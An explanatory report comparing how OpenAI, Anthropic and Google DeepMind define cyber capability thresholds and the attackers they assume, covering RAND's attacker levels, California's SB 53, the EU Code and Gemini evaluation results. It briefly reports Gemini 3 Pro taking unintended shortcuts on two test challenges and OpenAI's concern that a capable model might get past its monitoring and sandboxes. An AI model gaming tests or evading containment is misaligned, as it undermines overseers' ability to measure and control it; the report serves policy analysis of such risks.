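# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind describe attackers in their cyber capability thresholds

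## What a cyber threshold is and how it can describe an attacker

A cyber capability threshold is a level of hacking ability at which an AI developer has promised to apply stronger safeguards to a model. Developers set these thresholds in documents known as frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies count hacking among the dangers of their models, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws could help an attacker do a great deal of damage. The main texts of their current frameworks mostly do not specify who that attacker would be.

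METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds.

In a framework, a developer promises to apply safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. The threshold is the ability that the model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route, which is called a "threat model". The developer has to test the model thoroughly, since a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of the model, for instance by refusing certain requests or by restricting access to customers whose identity the company has checked. Others protect the model's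 weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without restrictions. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions for halting deployment if the safeguards are not ready, and eight set conditions for halting development.

Developers care about risk but define their thresholds by ability. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, argues that the alternatives have worse problems. A risk threshold would state an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm directly, but nobody can estimate those reliably. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Developers can test for an ability, and it has some connection with harm. How close that connection is depends on facts outside the model, above all who uses it and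 what they could already do.

### Four ways to word a threshold

The example sentences below are invented, and real thresholds are usually longer and less tidy.

A developer can name the attacker whom the model helps, as in "The model enables a person with no security training to break into a company's network." This claim is about the difference between what the person achieves with the model and without it, which is usually called uplift. The baseline is whatever tools and help the tester allows the person working without the model.

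That leaves the tester to decide the attacker's background, how much time they have, and what baseline to compare the model with. "No security training" could describe a schoolchild or a professional programmer, and either might have a weekend or six months. The baseline might be a search engine, last year's AI models, or a free model that anyone can download. This choice matters because a new model that looks alarming compared with a search engine can look unremarkable compared with the free model. Developers have sometimes specified the baseline in their thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline stops a developer from comparing each model only with its slightly weaker predecessor, which would make every improvement look small.

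Developers describe the size of the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these words leave the decision to each company's judgment. It also raises the possibility that a model might help a very large number of beginners a little, so that defenders are overwhelmed even though no single beginner manages a major attack. Tests on individuals can't settle this problem by themselves.

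A developer can also describe a task, such as "The model finds an unknown flaw in a popular web browser and writes a working attack on it without human help." Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the software's maker has had zero days to fix it. Nearly every company in the Forum treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. Task descriptions suit testers because testing them requires only a model, a task and a way to check the answer, not human volunteers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets one such threshold at a model that can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

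The tester must still decide how many attempts the model gets, how much computing it may use and what counts as human help, since someone has to choose the browser and set up the tools. The threshold is also the same for all users, although an amateur may gain much more from the model than a skilled criminal group whose members can already do what it does.

A threshold can instead describe a target, such as "The model can take over a fully patched office network that a competent team maintains." In security, a hardened target is a system that its owners defend to a good professional standard. The Forum found "hardened", "patched" and "state of the art" in several thresholds, but little agreement about which practices would satisfy them. Meta is more specific than most. Its threshold refers to a "best-practice-protected" corporate environment and gives full patching and multi-factor authentication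 (a second proof of identity at login) as examples. To test such a threshold, developers can use a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model can attack things safely. Whoever builds the range then decides, in effect, what "hardened" means. Ranges also tend to lack live defenders, as the Forum points out, so a model's success on one is weaker evidence that it could take over a real company's network than it seems.

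The last option is to state the harm: "The model makes possible a cyberattack that costs more than a billion dollars." This comes closest to what the public would want to prevent, but it is the hardest to test because nobody can run the attack. The tester has to assume an attacker, a victim, a path by which the damage spreads and a speed of repair, then estimate the cost. The Forum suggests learning from past catastrophes such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. That helps with estimating the cost, but not much with identifying who would have launched the attack only with a model's assistance.

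Real thresholds combine these elements. Microsoft's "High" level, for example, combines a low-to-medium skilled actor with highly disruptive attacks, which may target critical infrastructure or use zero-days. The Frontier Model Forum sees an industry consensus forming around two dangers: models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks on their own.

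The Forum's own table of thresholds, which covers six companies as of January 2026, seems to give less support for the part about non-experts. Only the entries for Amazon and Microsoft describe the attacker's skill. Amazon refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work. The Forum acknowledges that frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's "Critical" level is an exception, since it includes help to a "well-resourced and expert actor" against hardened targets.

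### RAND's five levels of attacker

"Amateur" and "state programme" are loose terms. RAND, an American research institute, has made the most detailed public attempt to define them more precisely. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND sorted hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, in consultation with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which specify the people, time and money involved at each level.

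| Level and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the victim |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
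| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals (or an insider with far fewer resources) | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (the insider has access) |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
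| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures describe a single operation, not a whole organisation. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 is for the handful of operations that the most capable states give the highest priority. "A state attacker" can therefore fall into more than one tier. RAND also treats its titles as illustrations, so if a title and a definition conflict, the definition applies. A three-week job by one competent professional with $10,000 is an OC2 operation even if a government is paying.

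RAND built the scale for defenders, to work out how well a company must guard its model weights against theft. It paired each attacker level with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that has a good chance of stopping that attacker (at SL5, only a plausible chance). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same five attacker levels for protecting the know-how behind the models. Neither report is meant to assess what a model can do for its users.

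A safety framework deals with two kinds of attacker, the thief who might steal the model and the user whom the model might help. METR found measures against theft in eleven of the twelve policies it reviewed. A developer can describe the thief precisely without describing the user.

A developer would need to do a good deal of extra work before it could use the levels to describe the user too, for example by writing that a model "raises an OC1 operation to OC3". The levels list an operation's inputs, but a threshold also needs some account of the results. RAND did ask experts how feasible 38 methods of attack were at each level, but the experts were scoring the theft of weights from an average technology company with only commonplace security, and the methods included bribery and armed break-ins. The experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower levels. In addition,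 an OC5 operation is formidable partly because of its legal cover and decades of accumulated access, which no language model supplies.

The categories' purpose strongly shaped OC3, which puts ten experienced hackers in the same class as a single disgruntled employee because robust protection against either takes a comparable investment. That grouping makes sense for a defender, but the two are very different for someone judging what a model adds. The hackers are skilled but need access, which the employee already has, though the employee may need skill.

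The scale might transfer more easily to thresholds about targets. If "hardened" meant SL3, the level at which a system can likely stop OC3 attackers, a tester would at least have a stated standard to build to. The threshold would then describe the attacker indirectly, through the level of defence.

### What the law adds

Developers wrote their first frameworks voluntarily. In 2025 California required the largest developers to have them, and the European Union published a code that calls for similar ones.

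California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These companies must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but each company chooses its own.

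The statute does define the catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This is a harm wording, but it also depends on how the model is involved. For cyberattacks, the model must be acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", while for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, expert-level assistance to a person is enough. Read literally, the cyber clause does not cover a model that coaches a human hacker through an attack that causes over $1 billion in damage.

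SB 53 also contains something close to a baseline. It excludes risks from information that people could get in substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). A company therefore cannot claim this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

The EU's Code of Practice dates from 10 July 2025 and is voluntary to sign, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines cyber offence as risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems. The definition includes "significantly lowering the barriers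 to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved in offensive cyber operations". It therefore covers competent groups that become more destructive, which a threshold about beginners alone would miss, as well as amateurs who become competent.

Signatories must also sort each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These tiers need not be numerical, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of five companies, including the three here, sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. An appendix adds that when testers try to draw out a model's full abilities, they must at least match what the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" could draw out. Someone therefore has to decide who those actors are before the test can start. The choice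 matters because an amateur may only type requests into a chat window, whereas a well-funded group may retrain a stolen model and build its own software around it.

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to these rules by each adding a second framework to their voluntary one. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as the company's voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers both the Californian law and the EU Code, although OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind had not added a second framework when the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reviewed the latest version of its existing one. Having two frameworks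 matters most for Anthropic, whose compliance framework has tiers for cyber offence while its main policy now has no cyber threshold.

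## Google DeepMind: from helping an amateur to a threshold with no named attacker

Google DeepMind's first framework had a threshold for models that could help an amateur carry out serious cyberattacks. The amateur was gone from the second version, less than nine months later, and no later version names an attacker instead. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. These are the operative words of its cyber CCLs in all four versions:

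| Version | Threshold | Operative words | Attacker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | Cyber autonomy level 1 | "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture" | None |
| 1.0 | Cyber enablement level 1 | "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" | An amateur |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | Cyber autonomy level 1 | "drastically reduce the cost" of "end-to-end cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture" | None |
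| 2.0 | Cyber uplift level 1 | "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks", with savings of "an order of magnitude or more" | None |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | Cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Same as 3.0 | None |

### What changed in each version

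The enablement level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* reflected Google DeepMind's worry that a model could help an amateur carry out severe attacks on important targets, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. These attacks take expertise at every stage, and a model could get an amateur through the difficult ones. The autonomy level concerned "opportunistic" attacks, in which the attacker takes whichever victim turns out to be vulnerable. People with little expertise can already break into poorly defended organisations, but a model could make such attacks cheap enough to run in large numbers.

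Version 1.0 does not define the amateur. It also has no cyber threshold for help to experts, although for biological weapons it has one level for non-experts and another for people with a PhD or more. So a model that made an experienced criminal group ten times as productive against well-defended companies, but that amateurs could still do little with, might have crossed neither cyber threshold.

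Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) closed the gap by measuring cost instead of skill, and it dropped "amateur" and "opportunistic" from the thresholds. The new uplift level applied to any model that made high-impact attacks about ten times cheaper, whoever the attacker was. The accompanying reasoning described "fairly well-resourced threat actors", nearly the opposite of amateurs, who could attack critical businesses, government bodies and infrastructure at lower cost and therefore more often. The autonomy level remained but was looser, with full automation now only an example of how a model might cut costs. Its reasoning still mentioned "individuals with limited expertise", the last reference to amateurs in the cyber part of the framework.

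Google DeepMind did not explain this change in much detail. In version 2.0's discussion of future work, the company mentions that it had updated its thresholds and the threat models behind them, but does not discuss the amateur. Two months later, Google DeepMind (2025) partly explained the change in a blog post, writing that the updated framework recognised that AI could automate and accelerate attacks and lower attackers' costs, which raises the risk of attacks at greater scale. That is a good reason to add cost but not to remove the amateur, since the company could have had a threshold for each. The weapons threshold in version 2.0 still referred to a "low-resourced actor".

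Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed the autonomy level and the tenfold saving, the only number that has ever appeared in the cyber thresholds. In the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened our CCL definitions" to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. Since the new version replaces a tenfold cost reduction with an unspecified amount of harm, "sharpened" makes more sense if it means that the thresholds now cover less. A model that could cheaply attack thousands of small clinics and schools would have crossed the old autonomy level, but under version 3.0 someone must first decide whether those attacks are "high impact" and whether the harm is severe.

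Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) kept the definition of the cyber threshold and strengthened only the security recommended for it. It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Mass attacks on poorly defended organisations seem to fit that description well, but Google created these levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might undermine human control. It said that it may add others.

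Version 3.1 appears to be current. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assessed a new model against critical and tracked levels.

### The current wording, clause by clause

In the threshold, Google refers to "sufficient uplift" without specifying who receives it. Elsewhere in the document, Google defines misuse as "threat actors" using a model's capabilities to cause harm, but that term covers both a teenager and an intelligence agency. Google also doesn't specify how much uplift is sufficient, except that it must be enough to produce the harm described in the threshold. A tester therefore has to work backwards from that harm to determine how much help is too much.

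The current cyber entry gives no examples of the next phrase, "high impact cyber attacks". Version 1.0 mentioned national infrastructure in the threshold itself, and version 2.0 listed several kinds of target in its reasoning. The best guide to the phrase is now the set of real attacks that Google studied for its threat modelling. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company chose more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous fifteen years, including ransomware, data theft, espionage by states, attacks on infrastructure and worms (malware that spreads by itself). The effects of such attacks vary widely, since a successful spying operation may break nothing, while a worm can shut down companies that its author had never heard of.

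Interpreting "additional expected harm at severe scale" requires several decisions, and Google has made one of them. In a footnote to the weapons threshold, it defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI. The footnote also covers the other misuse thresholds.

Google uses that baseline only to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, and a competitor's model can't keep Gemini below the threshold. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached it, Google may also consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and poorly safeguarded, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk.

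"Expected" harm is harm weighted by its probability, so an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of an attack that costs $100 billion counts as $1 billion. It is less clear whether "at severe scale" applies to the total or to each incident. If it applies to the total, a thousand additional attacks that cost $1 million each would also count as $1 billion. If it applies to each incident, those attacks might not count at all. Google doesn't give a figure for "severe", whereas California's law gives one for "catastrophic". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the weapons thresholds on similar grounds, because they separate "significant" from "severe" harm without explaining how the two differ in practice.

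### Why the weapons threshold still has an attacker

The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold in version 3.1 applies to a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift "in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm at severe scale. The harm is the same as in the cyber threshold, but here a tester knows roughly whom the model has to help and that there is a set of scenarios in which to look for that help. Google doesn't attach a budget or a number of people to "low to medium resourced", so the phrase is much looser than RAND's five levels. It does at least exclude a national weapons programme, while the cyber threshold doesn't exclude any attacker.

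Google has not explained the difference, but there is a plausible reason for it. In version 1.0, the company argued that many biological threats were out of reach of non-experts because they lacked knowledge. If lack of knowledge prevents most attacks, it matters a great deal whether the person receiving help already has that knowledge. In hacking, however, capable groups attack companies every day, and are limited more by time and labour than by lack of knowledge. A model could therefore greatly increase the damage they do even if it didn't enable anyone new to hack.

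State actors appear in the cyber entry of version 3.1 only as possible thieves of the model. In explaining how well developers should protect the model's weights, Google writes that models able to greatly assist cyberattacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It then argues against very strict security, saying that defenders could automate their work too, society could adapt to a theft, and stricter measures would slow innovation. The standard it recommends, "Security Level 2+", is designed mainly around attackers other than states. It takes RAND's second security level and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". The possible extra measures do include practice attacks that simulate advanced persistent threat groups, the industry's term for skilled hackers who stay in a network for a long time and often work for governments.

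The weapons entry has a neater argument for moderate security. The people who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources, and are unlikely to be able to mount a theft at the level of RAND's OC3, the tier of cybercrime syndicates. This argument depends on knowing who the user is, and it doesn't work for cyber because a state that would benefit from the model may also be quite capable of stealing it. That may be why Google's cyber entry relies on better defences and social adaptation instead. The cyber entry also doesn't mention that a state could more easily open an account and use the model as a customer.

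### How Google judged the Gemini models

Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL to get a warning before a model reaches it. In version 1.0, Google aimed to get the warning when a model was still a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (a combined measure of computing, data and better algorithms) or three months of fine-tuning away from the CCL. Version 3.1 describes alert thresholds only as "marginally earlier" than CCLs. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If Google finds the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

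Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it too. Google concluded that both models were below the CCL. It concluded the same about Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and its report on that model describes the evidence in some detail.

The main test was a set of 50 hacking challenges that Google developed with an outside company. They cover finding information about a target, building hacking tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden during and after an operation. Google concentrated on the twelve hardest, which it set at the level of an experienced security professional. Each one isolates a task that might hold up a real attack, such as writing a working exploit for a known flaw. The model could run commands and Python scripts and search the web. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only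 once.

Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the twelve challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven. In two of those, it found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided the model could probably have solved both challenges properly, and counted both as solved.

A score of eleven out of twelve leaves almost no room to measure improvement in the next model. Google had expected this and had already commissioned thirteen harder challenges, each simulating a whole attack. The model might have to study the target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and exploit another flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the thirteen from start to finish. Google called this result preliminary but used it to confirm that the model was still below the CCL. Outside testers found the model faster than people at some tasks, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse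 engineering (working out how a finished program functions), but weaker on hard ones.

The zero is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out attacks like these on its own, but weaker evidence about uplift. Suppose a model completes each of four independent stages one time in ten. It would finish the whole chain about once in 10,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero even with 200 tries. But a competent hacker using the model could repeat each stage until it worked and get through all four in about forty tries. Google's account of uplift includes partial automation of an attack, so it would be useful to know how far Gemini 3 Pro got in the thirteen challenges, but the report gives only the end-to-end score.

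Google's security experts reviewed the scores alongside the threat modelling rather than treating them as an automatic pass or fail. For that modelling, one or two specialists per case had estimated what each phase of a past attack cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, its rule is to treat the model as though it might have and apply safeguards. It decided that the evidence on Gemini 3 Pro was clear enough not to need this rule, but continued to apply cyber safeguards as a precaution.

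Google reached a similar verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model card, which *ConductAtlas' Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes, reports greater cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro had. The model reached the alert threshold but not "the levels of uplift required for the CCL". By then, Google had changed the CCL's definition once while the alert remained in force. The published scores don't show whether the alert has lasted because Google sets its alerts cautiously, which would be reassuring, or because the CCL is so loosely defined that a model can improve a lot without clearly reaching it.

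When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, access depended on who the user was. Google first offered the model to a select group of trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). The company said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Later the same month, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised the next model in the series as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities.

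Version 3.1 of the framework allows Google to give a model to a small number of trusted testers without a full capability assessment if its governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. To vet those testers, Google needs some idea of whom to exclude.

### What attacker the tests assumed

In Google's challenges, the model worked without a human attacker, inside software that Google had written to help it plan and run commands. The result is most informative about someone who can set up an AI agent and leave it to attack a target. That person needn't be a good hacker, but does need a model that won't refuse, enough money for up to 200 attempts, and either a target where up to 199 failures won't alert anybody or a copy of the target to practise on.

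The report uses "experienced cybersecurity professional" to describe the difficulty of the tasks, not the user. A model that scores eleven out of twelve could help an amateur a lot and a professional only a little.

The threat modelling doesn't single out an attacker either, since it draws on past attacks ranging from ransomware to state espionage. Google writes that the tests aim to estimate the "average amount of cost reduction" that the model would offer people attempting high-impact attacks. That average depends heavily on which attackers are included and how much weight each receives. If a model saves a small gang 90% of its costs and an intelligence agency 5%, the average could fall almost anywhere between those figures. The report's cybersecurity section gives neither the weights nor the average.

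The weapons tests in the same report show why it is useful for a threshold to name an attacker. Experts tried to get information from Gemini 3 Pro that would help specified actors, and compared it with what those actors could find on the web. They judged that the answers lacked the detail that low to medium resourced actors would need. Outside testers reported that the model might save time for people with technical training but was of little use to people with less, and sometimes hindered them. Google could compare these findings directly with its weapons threshold, because that threshold specifies whose gain matters. The report has no comparable finding on which kinds of hacker gain from the model.

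### Is it better to leave the attacker out?

There is a good argument for Google's decision to stop naming an attacker. A hospital that loses its computer systems is harmed just as much whether the attackers are experts or amateurs. If a threshold is meant to prevent severe harm, it should cover all of that harm. Naming any attacker leaves some of it out, as version 1.0 did by naming an amateur. Naming an amateur can also cause false alarms, because a model that turns beginners into mediocre hackers might do little damage if most important targets can already keep mediocre hackers out. Google makes a version of this argument when it writes that its updated method assesses expected harm in the real world "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation".

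A company can still consider attackers after removing them from the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers' threat models include assumptions about attackers' skills, tools and resources, and that these assumptions cover everyone from novices to advanced persistent threat groups. A short threshold about harm, supported by detailed threat models, is sensible. But outsiders can check the result only if they can see those threat models, including the assumptions about who attacks and how often.

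The main objection is that harm is harder to measure than help to a particular person, and any estimate of it still depends on how many attackers there are and what they can already do. Google acknowledges that its harm estimates for weapons scenarios are "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. There is much more data on cyberattacks, which helps, but most of it comes from attackers who had no AI. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind cautioned that it was unclear how much real-world harm would result from reaching a CCL. Since version 3.0, the definition of the cyber CCL has included that uncertain link between capability and harm.

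Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but further analysis later did. Google then adopted version 3.0 of its framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The newer Gemini 3 Pro did better on one set of biology tests and about the same on another, but it did not reach the alert threshold under the new framework. Google may well be right that the old alert was too sensitive, but without the numbers behind the new one, outsiders can't tell whether it reflects a better estimate of harm or a more convenient one. The cyber alert stayed in force through the change.

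Version 2.0 suggests that Google could set a measurable threshold without naming an attacker. Its uplift threshold mentioned no attacker but included a number, so experts could at least argue about whether a model made an attack ten times cheaper. Google still uses its cyber tests to estimate such savings, but it no longer specifies in the framework how large a saving would be too much.

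## OpenAI: thresholds that describe targets rather than attackers

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by how well defended the target is and how much of the attack the model carries out alone. The first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, had four levels for each danger, from Low to Critical. A model could reach Medium in cybersecurity by making human operators much more productive at important hacking tasks. It reached High if it could develop proof-of-concept attacks on hardened targets without human intervention, or if it could carry out an operation from start to finish after somebody gave it a detailed strategy. Version 2, from April 2025, has only High and Critical, so it no longer has a cyber level based on human productivity.

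In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". This includes models that automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" and models that automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", presumably flaws that an attacker could use in a real operation.

A model can also reach Critical in two ways. It can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a general goal.

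OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing a model that has reached High. At Critical, the safeguards must also cover the model's development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The framework covers severe harm, which for OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

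Google DeepMind's first framework had a threshold for automated attacks on organisations with a "limited security posture". OpenAI starts with better-defended targets: a model can reach High by automating operations against reasonably hardened ones. A model that could break into thousands of badly run school networks wouldn't clearly meet that criterion. It might still reach High by removing some other bottleneck, because the definition introduces automation with the word "including", which suggests it is an example. OpenAI doesn't specify what else would count.

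### Where attackers appear in the framework

Other thresholds in the same table do describe people. A model reaches High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help in creating known threats to "novice" actors, whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make a weapon without human intervention. OpenAI's third category is AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in this category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. Cybersecurity is the only one of the three categories whose thresholds mention neither a person nor a baseline year.

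OpenAI does mention attackers when it explains why Critical matters. It says that exploits for "all software" could lead to catastrophe from "unilateral actors", or from the hacking of military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. A unilateral actor is presumably a person, group or government that could cause the catastrophe without anyone else's cooperation. The term doesn't specify the actor's skill or budget. The explanation also describes a more powerful model than the threshold does, since the threshold only requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems.

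OpenAI also refers to attackers when it decides which dangers to track. One of its five criteria is that the danger must be "net new", meaning that people could not bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An outcome can therefore be new because there are far more attacks, a different kind of attacker can carry them out, or they have become much cheaper.

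This criterion suggests that OpenAI's categories differ for much the same reason as Google's probably do. The biological threshold is about a new kind of attacker, while High in cybersecurity is about the scale of attacks that already happen. OpenAI says it is concerned that a model could automate and increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks" and upset the balance between attack and defence. That is a coherent reason not to describe the attacker, but measuring an increase in volume requires a baseline, and OpenAI doesn't give one.

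The attacker can also be the model itself. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber abilities and the ability to act independently for long periods might get past the monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach) used to control it. A threshold about autonomy makes sense for this attacker because there is no human whose skills a tester would need to know.

### Two restatements that set different bars

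OpenAI restated its High threshold in a December 2025 blog post, when it expected its models to reach that level soon. It said that a model at High could write working remote exploits for zero-days in "well-defended systems", or could "meaningfully assist" with complicated, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. A remote exploit works over a network, so the attacker does not need prior access to the victim's machine.

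The first half of the December restatement looks stricter than the framework. A model that can automatically find and exploit flaws in the ordinary web software that small companies use would reach High under the framework, because those flaws are probably "operationally relevant". It would meet the first half of the restatement only if the flaws were zero-days and the systems were well defended.

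The second half looks looser. A model "meaningfully assists" with a stealthy intrusion if it helps a skilled intruder stay hidden in a factory's network, even if it can't run the attack alone. Under the framework, a tester would have to decide whether help without automation removes a bottleneck to scaling.

Neither half refers to the number or skill of attackers. But Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) explained that the warning mattered because the models could significantly increase the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks. That is the usual worry about amateurs, and a reader could easily assume that High measures that increase.

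OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote for Californian and European law, comes closer to naming an attacker. It defines the risk of cyber offence using the EU Code's language about lowering barriers for malicious actors, and divides that risk into three tiers. Tier 1 includes help equivalent to what public resources provide, as well as technical assistance to operations that use known methods. Tier 2 uses the wording of the High threshold but adds that the model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

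| Document | Level | Operative words | Who receives the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Not specified |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Critical | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new strategies against hardened targets | Not specified |
| Blog post, December 2025 | High | Zero-day remote exploits against "well-defended systems", or help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions | Not specified |
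| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tier 2 | "substantial capability uplift", by the same routes as High | "small organizations" |
| Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tier 3 | Nearly the same as Critical | Not specified |

The addition makes Tier 2, as written, narrower than High. A model that removed bottlenecks only for large state agencies would reach High but not Tier 2. OpenAI doesn't define "small organisation", which could mean a criminal gang or a company with fifty staff but doesn't naturally describe a lone beginner. So although OpenAI lists lower barriers to entry as part of the risk, none of its tiers has a separate test for whether a beginner could overcome them.

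The two frameworks also differ in the harm they are meant to prevent. The Frontier Governance Framework includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the financial figure in the Preparedness Framework is hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet the two frameworks describe the cyber abilities at their top two levels almost identically. Those abilities may therefore appear too late to warn of a $1 billion attack, or earlier than needed to warn of one that costs hundreds of billions.

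### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model at High

OpenAI's models improved quickly during 2025 at capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Axios reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In the *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max system card*, OpenAI judged that model to be below the High threshold but expected to cross it "in the near future". OpenAI also judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High.

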